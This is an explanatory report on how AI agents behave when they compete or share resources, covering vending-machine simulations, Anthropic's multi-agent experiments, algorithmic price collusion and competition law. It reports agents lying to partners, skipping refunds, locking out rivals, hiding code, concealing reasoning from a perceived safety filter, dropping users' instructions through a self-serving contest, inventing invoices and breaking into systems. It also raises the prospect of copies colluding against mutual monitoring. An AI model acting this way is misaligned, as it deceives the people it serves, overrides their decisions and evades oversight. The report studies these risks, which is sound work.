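It is harder to explain why agents on the same side mislead each other so often. Scarcity seems to be part of the reason, since fabrication rose two- to sevenfold from the early rounds to the late ones as the settlement's resources ran down. Some of the impulsive cases may also be closer to careless promises than to lies, because an agent that offers food it turns out not to have may not have meant to mislead its partner. Andon Labs' stricter rule, which requires evidence that the agent knew the truth, might well give a lower figure for the same conversations. The results also come only from GPT-5.4, so they may partly reflect how that model phrases things to sound cooperative.

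### Do the agents think it is a game?

The main objection to the vending results is that the agents often know the shop isn't real. People bluff and betray each other in board games without being dishonest in business, and a model might make the same distinction. The agents' reasoning gives this some support. For example, Fable 5 reasoned that it could reasonably skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

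Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can reliably tell a video game from real life, but nobody has established that models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports the same reply and notes that the models knew they were competing against other models. An agent that treats lying as acceptable in a simulation is safe only if it never mistakes a real shop for a simulated one. The two can look nearly identical to the agent, because it sees both as emails, stock lists and account balances.

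The reply shows only that the behaviour could carry over. Knowing about the test can affect a model in other ways. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 remembered the paper describing the benchmark, took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, bargained weakly and came twelfth in the single-player test. Suspicion seems to have made this model cautious. Another model might behave well because it suspects a test, and the simulation would then understate the problem.

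Researchers can't yet correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness of a test shaped a choice by Claude Mythos 5.2, in 43% of its audit transcripts, while giving little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. TechFeed points to an apparent conflict between Anthropic's release material for Opus 5, which reported the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and the broken truces that Andon Labs reported five days later. Both can be true, because an audit and a year of competition for money give a model different reasons to lie.

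Tests with real money avoid part of the objection. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible, and ran for 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately voided them. This shows that a model can be dishonest in pursuit of profit outside a simulation. But it involved only one model dealing with people, so it is little evidence of whether agents would form or break cartels with one another. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* now has AI-run businesses compete for profit in the real world. The businesses listed on its page have made at most a handful of sales, too few for them to gain much from a price agreement.

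### How much a few games can show

Andon Labs bases its Arena findings on four to six games per group of models. A game may contain hundreds of emails between agents, but they are not independent evidence, because one early proposal can determine how the whole year goes. A model that colluded in half of its games would have about a 6% chance of not colluding in any of four games, so the absence of collusion in the September models' games does not prove that they never collude.

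Opus 5 colluded in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 colluded in none of its four. If the two were equally inclined to collude, a difference this large would happen by chance about once in 200 times. However, they faced different rivals. Opus 5 played against GPT-5.6 Sol, which proposed price floors itself, while Opus 5.5 played against two models that never took part in a cartel. A fairer comparison would test each against the same two opponents.

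## Conflict and overload in shared computer systems

Agents can become rivals even when they have no sales or profits to compete for. Two agents may be told to change the same program in different ways, or may need the same limited computing time, possibly without either knowing that the other exists. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments that put copies of its Claude models in several situations like this. The agents sabotaged one another and overloaded a system they all needed.

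### Three copies with contradictory tasks

Anthropic based its main experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of one model worked on separate virtual machines (simulated computers). Each was told to convert a Python program on a fourth machine, but one was told to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes per model.

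Every model tested quickly assumed that agents interfering with its work were obstructing it on purpose, though they could have been colleagues with different orders. Agents locked their rivals' accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down rivals' processes, and disguised hostile code as harmless or as another agent's work. Each attack gave the other agents real evidence of hostility, so the mistaken assumption soon became true. Some agents recognised how severe their actions were. Claude Mythos Preview described removing the others' access as "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed this against an endless fight that would leave the program unusable.

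Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent stopped taking part, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest never settled. Most episodes with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly reached an outcome within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5's 120 episodes ended in a truce. In many truces, the agents left written apologies, removed their hostile code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in.

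The 98% covers only how the episodes ended. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out before reversing the lockout and agreeing to a truce. In a real company, an hour's lockout could take a website offline, and an apology would not undo the loss. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and can take forceful action more quickly.

The company also designed the test, ran it only on its own models and classified the outcomes itself. One of its most capable models got the best result. An outside group would need the prompts and records to check, for example, how the company distinguished a truce from a surrender.

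### A contest that favoured one side

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language and keep the best-performing version. The agent assigned to Rust, a language known for its speed, expected to win. In its reasoning, it called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions.

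The losing agents may not have been fooled, since they were copies of the same model and presumably knew as well as the Rust agent which language tends to be fast. The larger problem is that performance may not have been what the users cared about most. Suppose the Rust version would score 9 out of 10 for speed and 4 for ease of maintenance by the staff, and the TypeScript version 5 and 9. If the users weight both qualities equally, TypeScript wins by 14 points to 13, but a speed contest picks Rust. Speed is then a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense, and an agent with a stake in the result helped choose speed as the criterion.

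*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) argues that the truce worked but the agents failed as delegates, because two of the three users lost what they had asked for. That loss alone is a weak objection. A contest does less damage than a lockout, and if the program could end up in only one language, at least two users would be disappointed whatever the agents did.

A stronger objection is that the users had no say. A user may have asked for Go for reasons the agent can't see, such as a team that doesn't know Rust. The users might also have resolved the contradiction in a few minutes by talking to each other. The losing agents could have saved their versions, reported the conflict and left the decision to the users, as agents in some other truces did. Anthropic counts both kinds of ending as truces in its 98% figure, although only one lets the users decide.

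### Fighting without contradictory instructions

Seemant Sehgal, founder of the security company BreachLock, says in TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* that conflict is "a foreseeable outcome" when autonomous systems have competing objectives and the means to act. The researchers created both conditions by giving the agents instructions that could not all be met and administrator rights. The experiment therefore shows how such a conflict can develop, but not how often one would start in ordinary use.

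An accident at Anthropic suggests that agents can come into conflict even when their instructions don't. The system card for Mythos 5, a safety report Anthropic released with the model, describes agents working on mathematics problems. A faulty set-up sometimes started several of them in the same folder, with shared files and shared request limits. One agent could succeed without another failing, yet many of them shut down the agents they shared resources with and tried to protect themselves by launching decoys or disguising their processes. Some wrongly concluded that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and stopping them because of certain keywords, so they decided to hide their reasoning from it by using what they called a "disguised vocabulary".

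Anthropic found only one such case, and fights of this kind made up less than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. But most agents probably never share a folder with another by accident, so this figure is a poor measure of the risk when they do. A more useful figure would be the proportion of accidentally shared folders in which a fight broke out.

Agents can also interfere with each other when they share a goal. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game in a shared codebase. In the groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were added to the game. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes added, but mostly by avoiding files that others in their group were working on. Only Sonnet 5 agents did well while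 also sharing files.

Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the role existed only in the prompt and gave the agent no power to cancel work or control a budget.

### Why copies overload a shared resource

Copies of a model tend to act alike, which Anthropic partly blamed for the collusion in its pricing game. They do so even when they have many options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their working copy of the code the same name. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program. These coincidences are mostly harmless, but similar choices cause trouble when they all require the same scarce resource.

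In another experiment, agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that made requests 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,500 requests.

Each agent had an incentive to send extra requests. Suppose ten agents share a system that accepts one job per second, chosen at random from the requests. If nine agents each send one request per second and the tenth sends 30, the tenth accounts for 30 of the 39 requests and gets about 77% of the accepted jobs instead of 10%. If all ten send 30, each gets 10% again, but the system has to handle 300 requests per second instead of ten.

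This is a social dilemma that ten different models or ten impatient people could also fall into, so the experiment doesn't establish that similarity caused the flood. Establishing that would require a comparison with a mixed group of models. The 117 accepted jobs are also hard to interpret without knowing the system's capacity, because more patient agents might not have got any more jobs through.

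Similarity between agents affects when the load arrives. Suppose 100 agents share a server that can handle 20 requests per minute, and each agent has a 10% chance of sending one in any given minute. The average load is ten requests per minute whether the agents act independently or all act alike, but overload is much more likely if they act alike.

| How the agents choose | Average load | Minutes over capacity | Typical load in those minutes |
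|---|---|---|---|
| All independently | 10 | 0.08% | Just over 20 |
| All alike | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| 50 alike, 50 independently | 10 | 10% | About 55 |

Busy and idle agents mostly balance out when they choose independently, but when they choose alike, a server with twice the average capacity still fails in one minute out of ten. Agents in real use should vary more than Anthropic's copies, but the last row shows that this variety may not prevent failures if one model has a large share of the users.

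### When a copy expects its copies to agree

Similarity could also help agents cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma described at the start, two players that always choose alike each earn 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. But the agents in Anthropic's repeated version all defected together. If they had chosen independently, some would probably have kept cooperating for longer.

Theories of rational choice disagree about what such an agent should do. Causal decision theory recommends the action that causes the best results. An agent's choice does not cause its copy's choice, so this theory recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its copy will choose. If the two match with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average, and defecting is worth p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p. Evidential decision theory recommends cooperating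 when p is above two thirds.

Anthropic tested its models on written problems where the two theories give different answers. Models that understood the theories better or had more time to reason tended to favour the evidential one. Mythos 5 often considered functional decision theory, which recommends the choice that would be best if every copy of the same decision process made it. In 102 answers, the model worked out what this theory or a closely related one recommended. It followed the recommendation in 100, including 10 of the 12 where functional and evidential theory disagreed.

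These are answers to puzzles, and Mythos 5 may partly have been guessing which answer the test expected, so they don't show that its copies would share a queue sensibly. Copies that cooperated without communicating might avoid some overloads and conflicts, but Anthropic notes that such cooperation could also make it riskier to use copies of a model to monitor one another.

### Can safe agents form an unsafe group?

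*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that a "collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, one program that sends 30 requests per second to a job queue may be only a nuisance, but a thousand of them send 30,000 per second, and a test with a single agent would not reveal the problem.

Agents can also make worse decisions in a group than alone. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the choice. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%, which is worse than chance. Human groups make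 the same mistake. The experiment tested judgement rather than safety, but the near-perfect results of single agents were a very poor guide to how well groups would do.

Anderson applies the argument to safety and cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond showing that a group of agents may not accept human correction even if each agent does. Anderson's real examples include a hacking group that used Claude for espionage in 2025. The hackers created the dangerous combination deliberately, by having Claude divide the campaign into harmless-looking tasks and giving these to other Claude agents, so no single task revealed the attack.

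OpenAI's agents are a weaker example because they may not have been safe alone. During a test of their hacking skills, they broke into the AI company Hugging Face and used a hidden message board to share methods. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. The group seems to have made the agents more effective and more persistent. But Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had also turned off its monitoring and used models less likely to refuse hacking tasks.

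A similar doubt applies to the three agents with contradictory tasks. A Claude model that converts a program alone has no other agent to sabotage, so it may look safe only because nothing has provoked it. A tester could probably provoke the same aggression in a single agent by running a script that kept undoing its work. But as Anderson argues, a test of one agent can't show how a larger group would develop. A script would not have revealed that three Mythos 5 agents would settle their dispute with a contest and drop two users' instructions.

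## Real markets, preventive measures and the law

Researchers who study real markets don't know the competitive price and can't rerun the same market with one thing changed, as experimenters can in a simulation. Companies also rarely disclose what software sets their prices, so the best field evidence relies on indirect signs that they had started to use pricing algorithms. Most of that evidence predates language-model agents.

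### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations there have to report every price change to the authorities in real time, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country from 2016 to 2018, but they did not know which stations had bought the software.

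They inferred adoption from abrupt changes in how many times a day a station changed its price, how large those price changes were, and how quickly it responded to a rival. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these three measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that bought the software may have differed from others in ways that also affected their margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters makes this decision without regard to conditions at any one station.

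In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. In the January 2021 version of the study, margins in two-station markets did not change when only one station adopted. When both did, the average margin over the wholesale price rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%, and the average price rose by 4 cents, which adds €2 to the cost of a 50-litre tank. In the 2020 version, the estimated rise in margins was 28%, so the size depends on the method.

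Several details suggest that the software weakened competition. Margins did not change significantly at stations with no competitor in their postcode, though they should have risen there too if the software had only predicted demand better. In two-station markets, margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one might expect if the programs learned slowly. Stations in these markets also became more likely to match a rival's price cut at once, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station gains little from a price cut if its rival matches it before many drivers notice.

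However, the software may have been carrying out a policy people had chosen. A brand could have bought it to match local rivals' prices, and Shell had started a price-matching policy in Germany in 2015. Such a policy would also produce fast responses to price cuts, and it would matter only where a station had rivals. The researchers could not see the software's code or settings, so they could not tell whether it had learned to avoid competition or a manager had set it up to do so.

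The study can't isolate language-model agents, because its data end in 2018. The year-long delay may not apply to them, because in the simulated markets described earlier they usually reached high prices within 300 periods, without any training on the market.

### AI pricing across US companies

In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) covered far more industries with a cruder measure. They searched US online job postings from 2010 to early 2024 and counted a posting as an AI pricing job if it required AI skills and contained the word "pricing". These postings made up less than 1% of all pricing jobs over the period, but their share grew more than tenfold.

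The researchers then compared changes in this share with changes in companies' accounts from 2010 to 2023. A rise of one percentage point was associated with 0.259% more growth in a company's markup, which they measured as sales divided by the cost of the goods sold. A ten-point rise would correspond to a markup of about 1.54 rather than 1.50.

This is a correlation, and it is not very robust. The estimate is statistically significant only when the researchers control for the companies' characteristics in 2010. When they divided companies by size, the link with markups held only for the middle group, where it was 1.189% per point. For small and large companies, the estimates were slightly negative and could be due to chance.

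Job postings also don't reliably show which companies use AI to set prices. According to the Kansas City Fed, the consulting firm Deloitte posted the most AI pricing jobs, and the bank JPMorgan Chase came seventh. A consulting firm may hire people to work on its clients' prices, and "pricing" at a bank can mean valuing financial assets.

Even if AI pricing raises markups, collusion may not be the reason. Adams and colleagues explain their findings with a model of a seller that has no rivals and uses AI to learn what different customers will pay. Such pricing could also hurt buyers, but a rule against collusion would not help them. Like the German study, this one doesn't isolate language-model agents, because its measure covers all kinds of AI skills.

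### Where language-model agents already trade

Keppo and colleagues write that companies have only recently begun to set prices with language models, so researchers do not yet have large-scale public data. Their two examples are Anthropic's office shop and Delta Air Lines, which announced that generative AI helps set some of its domestic fares. The shop was tiny and had no rival run by another agent. Delta's case is commercially important, but "generative AI" covers more than language models, and the announcement does not show how the system responds to other airlines.

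On the buying side, the clearest example described so far is Anthropic's internal market, where agents spent real money on behalf of 69 employees. The market was too brief and its goods too varied to reveal much about lasting price agreements. For now, anyone choosing preventive measures has to rely mainly on simulations and theory.

### Warnings, penalties and a third seller

The simplest measure is to change an agent's instructions. Fish and colleagues found that two harmless-looking sets of instructions led to very different prices, so a company can change its agent's pricing by accident. Garra used DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the same two-seller market to compare a warning in the instructions with two stronger measures.

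The warning told agents that someone was monitoring the market, but nothing else changed. The second measure reduced the profits that agents saw when prices were high. In each period, the program calculated

profit shown = actual profit − φX,

where φ is a probability of detection that depends on how far the average market price is above the competitive level, and X is the seller's accumulated overcharges. If a seller earned 30, φ was 10% and X was 20, the agent would see a profit of 28. The agents did not know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their written plans that they suspected a penalty.

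The design follows an economic model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not affect the price a cartel eventually settles on, because the fine is the same whatever the cartel charges. But damages that grow with the overcharge give the cartel a reason to charge less.

The third measure added a seller that set random prices near the old competitive price. In the table, 0% is the competitive price and 100% is the monopoly price. Each condition had seven runs per instruction text.

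| Measure | Profit text: price | Position | Runs above competitive price | Undercutting text: price | Position | Runs above competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 57% | 7 | 1.40 | −17% | 2 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 24% | 6 | 1.45 | −4% | 4 |
| Hidden penalty | 1.51 | 8% | 3 | 1.43 | −9% | 2 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | −37% | 0 | 1.29 | −57% | 0 |

With the profit text, each measure brought the average price closer to the competitive level or below it, and the hidden penalty brought it closest to that level. The warning narrowed the gap between the two texts from 74 points to 29, but this overstates its success because about a quarter of the change came from higher prices under the undercutting text.

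Garra also reports that the gap between the texts was no longer statistically significant under the warning or the penalty. With seven runs per condition, a test can easily miss a real gap. The paper's tests compare the two texts under each measure rather than comparing prices with and without the measure, so they don't directly establish how much any measure lowered prices.

Each of the stronger measures would be hard to copy in a real market. To calculate the penalty, a regulator would need to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that sellers may not know themselves. It would also be penalising companies for high prices without showing that they had agreed on them. The third seller's prices were unpredictable, and it also took customers, as any new competitor would. A government can make it easier for companies to enter a market, but it can't easily provide a seller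 that charges random prices.

A careful company could instruct its agents today to avoid tacit collusion, which takes comparatively little work. When Keppo and colleagues gave their agents this instruction, most of the agents priced close to cost. A company that loses its profits this way has a strong incentive to remove the instruction, and outsiders would not see the change.

### Limits on data and rewards for price cuts

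Market rules have the advantage of applying regardless of an agent's instructions. One type limits what sellers know about each other. If rivals are less likely to notice a price cut, sellers have to be more patient to sustain a high price.

This reasoning supports a ban on sharing private data, such as the discounts that a landlord gives to individual tenants. It is harder to apply to public prices. Germany made petrol stations report their prices partly because the authorities feared tacit collusion, and navigation systems and phone apps now show drivers the cheapest station nearby. A pricing program can use the same data to detect a rival's price cut. Hiding the prices would make it harder to punish such cuts, but also harder for drivers to find a cheaper station.

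Online platforms have another option, which is to make price cuts more rewarding. Keppo and colleagues cite work by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest on platforms that show cheaper sellers more prominently. In the two-seller example used earlier, a price of $5.50 can last if both sellers have a discount factor d of at least 0.5. A seller that drops to $4 while its rival holds its price sells 7.5 units and earns $22.50. Suppose that better placement raises its sales to 10 units, so that it earns $30. Keeping the price high then pays only if

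d ≥ (30 − 20.25)/(30 − 18) ≈ 0.81.

The rule makes undercutting profitable, so the platform doesn't have to prove an agreement or identify a punishment strategy. But very patient sellers could still keep their prices high in this example, and a platform that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices.

An agent also has to know about the reward. A Q-learning program would have to discover it by chance when trying a price cut, while a language-model agent could read about it in the platform's terms. How buyers choose also matters. In Microsoft's simulated market, the leading models chose almost evenly among identical businesses, regardless of the businesses' positions in the search results. A rule that moves cheaper sellers up the list might therefore have little effect once agents do the shopping, unless the platform hides the expensive sellers altogether.

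### High prices without threats

A regulator could also try to ban algorithms that punish rivals for cutting prices. Many economists regard the threat of such punishment as the defining feature of collusion. On that view, sellers that charge high prices without such threats must be failing to maximise their profits, and competition should eventually correct their mistake.

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that pricing algorithms can keep prices above the competitive level without threatening to punish a competitor that undercuts them. The proof uses a market with two sellers, no production costs and a buyer who always takes the cheaper offer, at any price up to 1. The monopoly price is therefore 1 and the competitive price is close to 0. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) introduced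 general readers to the problem that such findings pose for regulators.

The first seller uses a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee, which means that over a long period its average profit will be at least about as high as if it had always charged the best single price, given what the rival actually charged. Many standard learning programs have this property. The second seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round and ignores what the first seller does, so it can't threaten the first seller.

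Suppose the second seller is equally likely to charge any price between 0 and 1. If the first seller charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. It earns the most, 0.25, at p = 0.5, so its program will learn to charge about 0.5. The second seller then makes the sale half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125 on average. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, far above the competitive price.

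The second seller can earn more by choosing its distribution more carefully. If prices are continuous and the second seller charges p or more with probability c/p for every p between c and 1, the first seller earns p × c/p = c at any price in that range. The first seller then has no reason to prefer a low price, and a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes it settle near 1. The second seller undercuts it most of the time and earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c is 1/e, or about 0.37. Each seller then earns about 0.37 and the buyer pays about 0.74, which matches what Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found when they computed the best distribution numerically.

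Neither seller is making a mistake. The first has no better price against that distribution. The second could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than the first, but the learning program would respond by lowering its own price. If the program has the somewhat stronger guarantee of no swap regret, the second seller can't gain in the long run from any other strategy. The two algorithms then form a Nash equilibrium with prices near the monopoly level.

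An investigator looking for threats would find nothing to object to. The second seller never reacts to its rival, and the first lowers its price only when a lower price would have earned more, as a competitive seller should. This adaptation arguably works as a threat, because it stops the second seller from undercutting more often, but a rule that banned it would also ban ordinary competition.

The second seller doesn't need a clever strategy either. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever that seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. This general guarantee is much weaker than the figure of 0.74, which comes from calculations for up to 200 possible prices. The model also assumes that buyers never leave without buying and that each seller can see the other's whole distribution of prices. The paper shows that a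 ban on threats would not rule out high prices, but it tests no language models, so it doesn't show how often language-model agents would arrive at such prices without threats.

### Testing agents before use

An alternative is to test pricing agents before companies use them and to certify those that pass. A tester can, for example, replay the same period with one forced price cut, which is impossible in a live market. Tran and Yu did this and found that only one of their nine prompted agents punished undercutting.

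Arunachaleswaran and colleagues discuss proposals by Hartline, Long and Zhang, and by Chassang and Ortner, to use swap regret as the standard. For each price that a seller charged, the auditor calculates how much more the seller could have earned in those rounds by charging a different price, with the rival's prices unchanged. In the two-seller example, when both sellers charge $5.50, each earns $20.25 per round. Either could have earned about $22.78 by charging $4.375 instead, so each has a regret of about $2.53 per round. When both charge $4, neither has any regret.

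This test catches sellers that keep prices high by mistake as well as those that collude. The auditor doesn't need to judge anyone's intentions or find a threat. If both sellers pass, theory predicts that the average price will approach the competitive level.

The standard does not work if only one seller has to meet it. In the market without threats, the first seller's program could meet it perfectly while the rival's random pricing kept prices high. The rival would fail the standard because it often charges far less than it needs to to win the sale. Certifying only large vendors' software would miss this rival, because a seller can set random prices with just a spreadsheet.

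Language-model agents raise further difficulties because a change of model, instructions or rival can change the price. Suppose a regulator wants to test four models with two instruction texts each. That makes eight agents and 36 possible pairings, including each agent with a copy of itself. If a pairing leads to high prices in one run out of ten, the regulator needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing them at least once, so testing all 36 pairings would take 1,044 runs.

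Computing costs need not be the main obstacle. Garra's experiments cost roughly $100 for about 84 runs of 300 periods, which suggests that the larger programme would cost around $1,200 with an equally cheap model. Leading models could cost far more, and Garra could not afford to repeat the original experiment with GPT-4.

The larger costs would come after the first test, because a company would need a new certificate whenever it edited its prompt or its vendor updated the model. This would burden small sellers most. An agent's memory also grows during use, so a certified agent might behave differently after a year with the same rivals. The vending-machine results suggest that some agents may also recognise the test. Certification would probably be most useful for products that many competitors buy, because a single fault in one of these could affect a whole market.

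### Why competition law needs an agreement

In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits contracts and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts can infer an agreement from indirect evidence, but similar prices alone do not prove one. Two petrol stations on the same road can see each other's signs, and a court could hardly order them not to react. With no agreement to prohibit, the court would have to decide what the right price was.

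The experiments fall on both sides of this line. The vending-machine agents that emailed each other about price floors left written evidence of an agreement, though a company might argue that it never authorised the emails. The pricing agents that never exchanged messages had no agreement, so their pricing would be lawful under this approach, even where they charged nearly the monopoly price. GPT-5.2's habit of matching every price cut would be lawful too.

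Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official who warned in 2025 of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". However, the department's best-known case over pricing software concerned people who had signed contracts.

### The RealPage case

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six property management companies to the case. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of alleged agreement. In the first, landlords agreed to share private data through the software, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. In the second, each landlord agreed with RealPage to use a product that, according to the complaint, both sides knew would align competitors' rents. The government therefore did not have to show that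 the landlords had agreed on a rent among themselves.

The complaint also objected to features of the software that did not depend on learning, including "guardrails" that overrode the model's normal recommendations in ways that tended to push rents up.

The Justice Department announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. Its main terms change what the software can use and how it works:

| Part of the system | Main restriction |
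|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | No private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions |
| Training the models | Private data must be at least 12 months old and not from active leases |
| Local effects | Existing models can't estimate effects for areas smaller than a state |
| Limits on price changes | Limits on decreases must match those on increases, and each landlord sets its own |
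| Accepting recommendations | Landlords must be free to reject them, and each sets its own rules for automatic acceptance |
| Supervision | A monitor for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months |

WSOC-TV reported that a federal judge in North Carolina later approved the settlement, and a July 2026 Justice Department filing refers to the final judgment as already entered. Courthouse News reports that the same court approved a separate settlement with Greystar, a landlord that manages more than 820,000 rental units.

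Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a Tennessee court approved settlements of those claims in October 2026. A group of states is still pursuing its own claims and, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, has asked the North Carolina court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes those claims moot.

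The outcome is a weak precedent for other pricing software. According to the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), RealPage accepted the terms without a trial and without admitting anything, and the court did not decide any question of fact or law. Still, the case shows that a company may have to change its product and pay a large sum.

The restrictions would also have made no difference in most of the pricing experiments. RealPage's software can still use a landlord's own data and data available to the general public, and Fish and colleagues' agents needed only their own results and their rival's visible prices. One narrower term is more relevant to the problem of similar agents. When a building has too little history, the software can use data from elsewhere, but it can't use the same outside data for competing owners in the same area. The Justice Department reasons that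 a common input could align their rents even if neither owner learned anything about the other.

### State and European rules

Two US states have gone further than the federal settlement. A New York law in force since December 2025 prohibits landlords from setting rents with software that gathers and analyses data from several owners to recommend rents or other lease terms. The law makes no exception for public data, but it applies only to housing.

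California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. A language model that rival shops used to track each other's prices might fit that description. But using a common pricing algorithm is illegal only as part of an agreement or conspiracy to restrain trade. The law separately bans coercing anyone into adopting the algorithm's recommended price. It also makes lawsuits easier to bring, because a complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. The law would probably still not cover two shops whose agents independently learned to keep prices high.

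EU law has a similar gap. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers agreements and also "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace competition with cooperation without a formal agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice has long held that companies may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. An agent that observes a rival's public price and decides not to undercut it seems to be adapting in this way.

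European policy is clearer about who is responsible when there is an agreement. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the company that uses it, much as an employee would be. A shop whose agent emailed rival shops to propose a minimum price could not escape liability by blaming the software.
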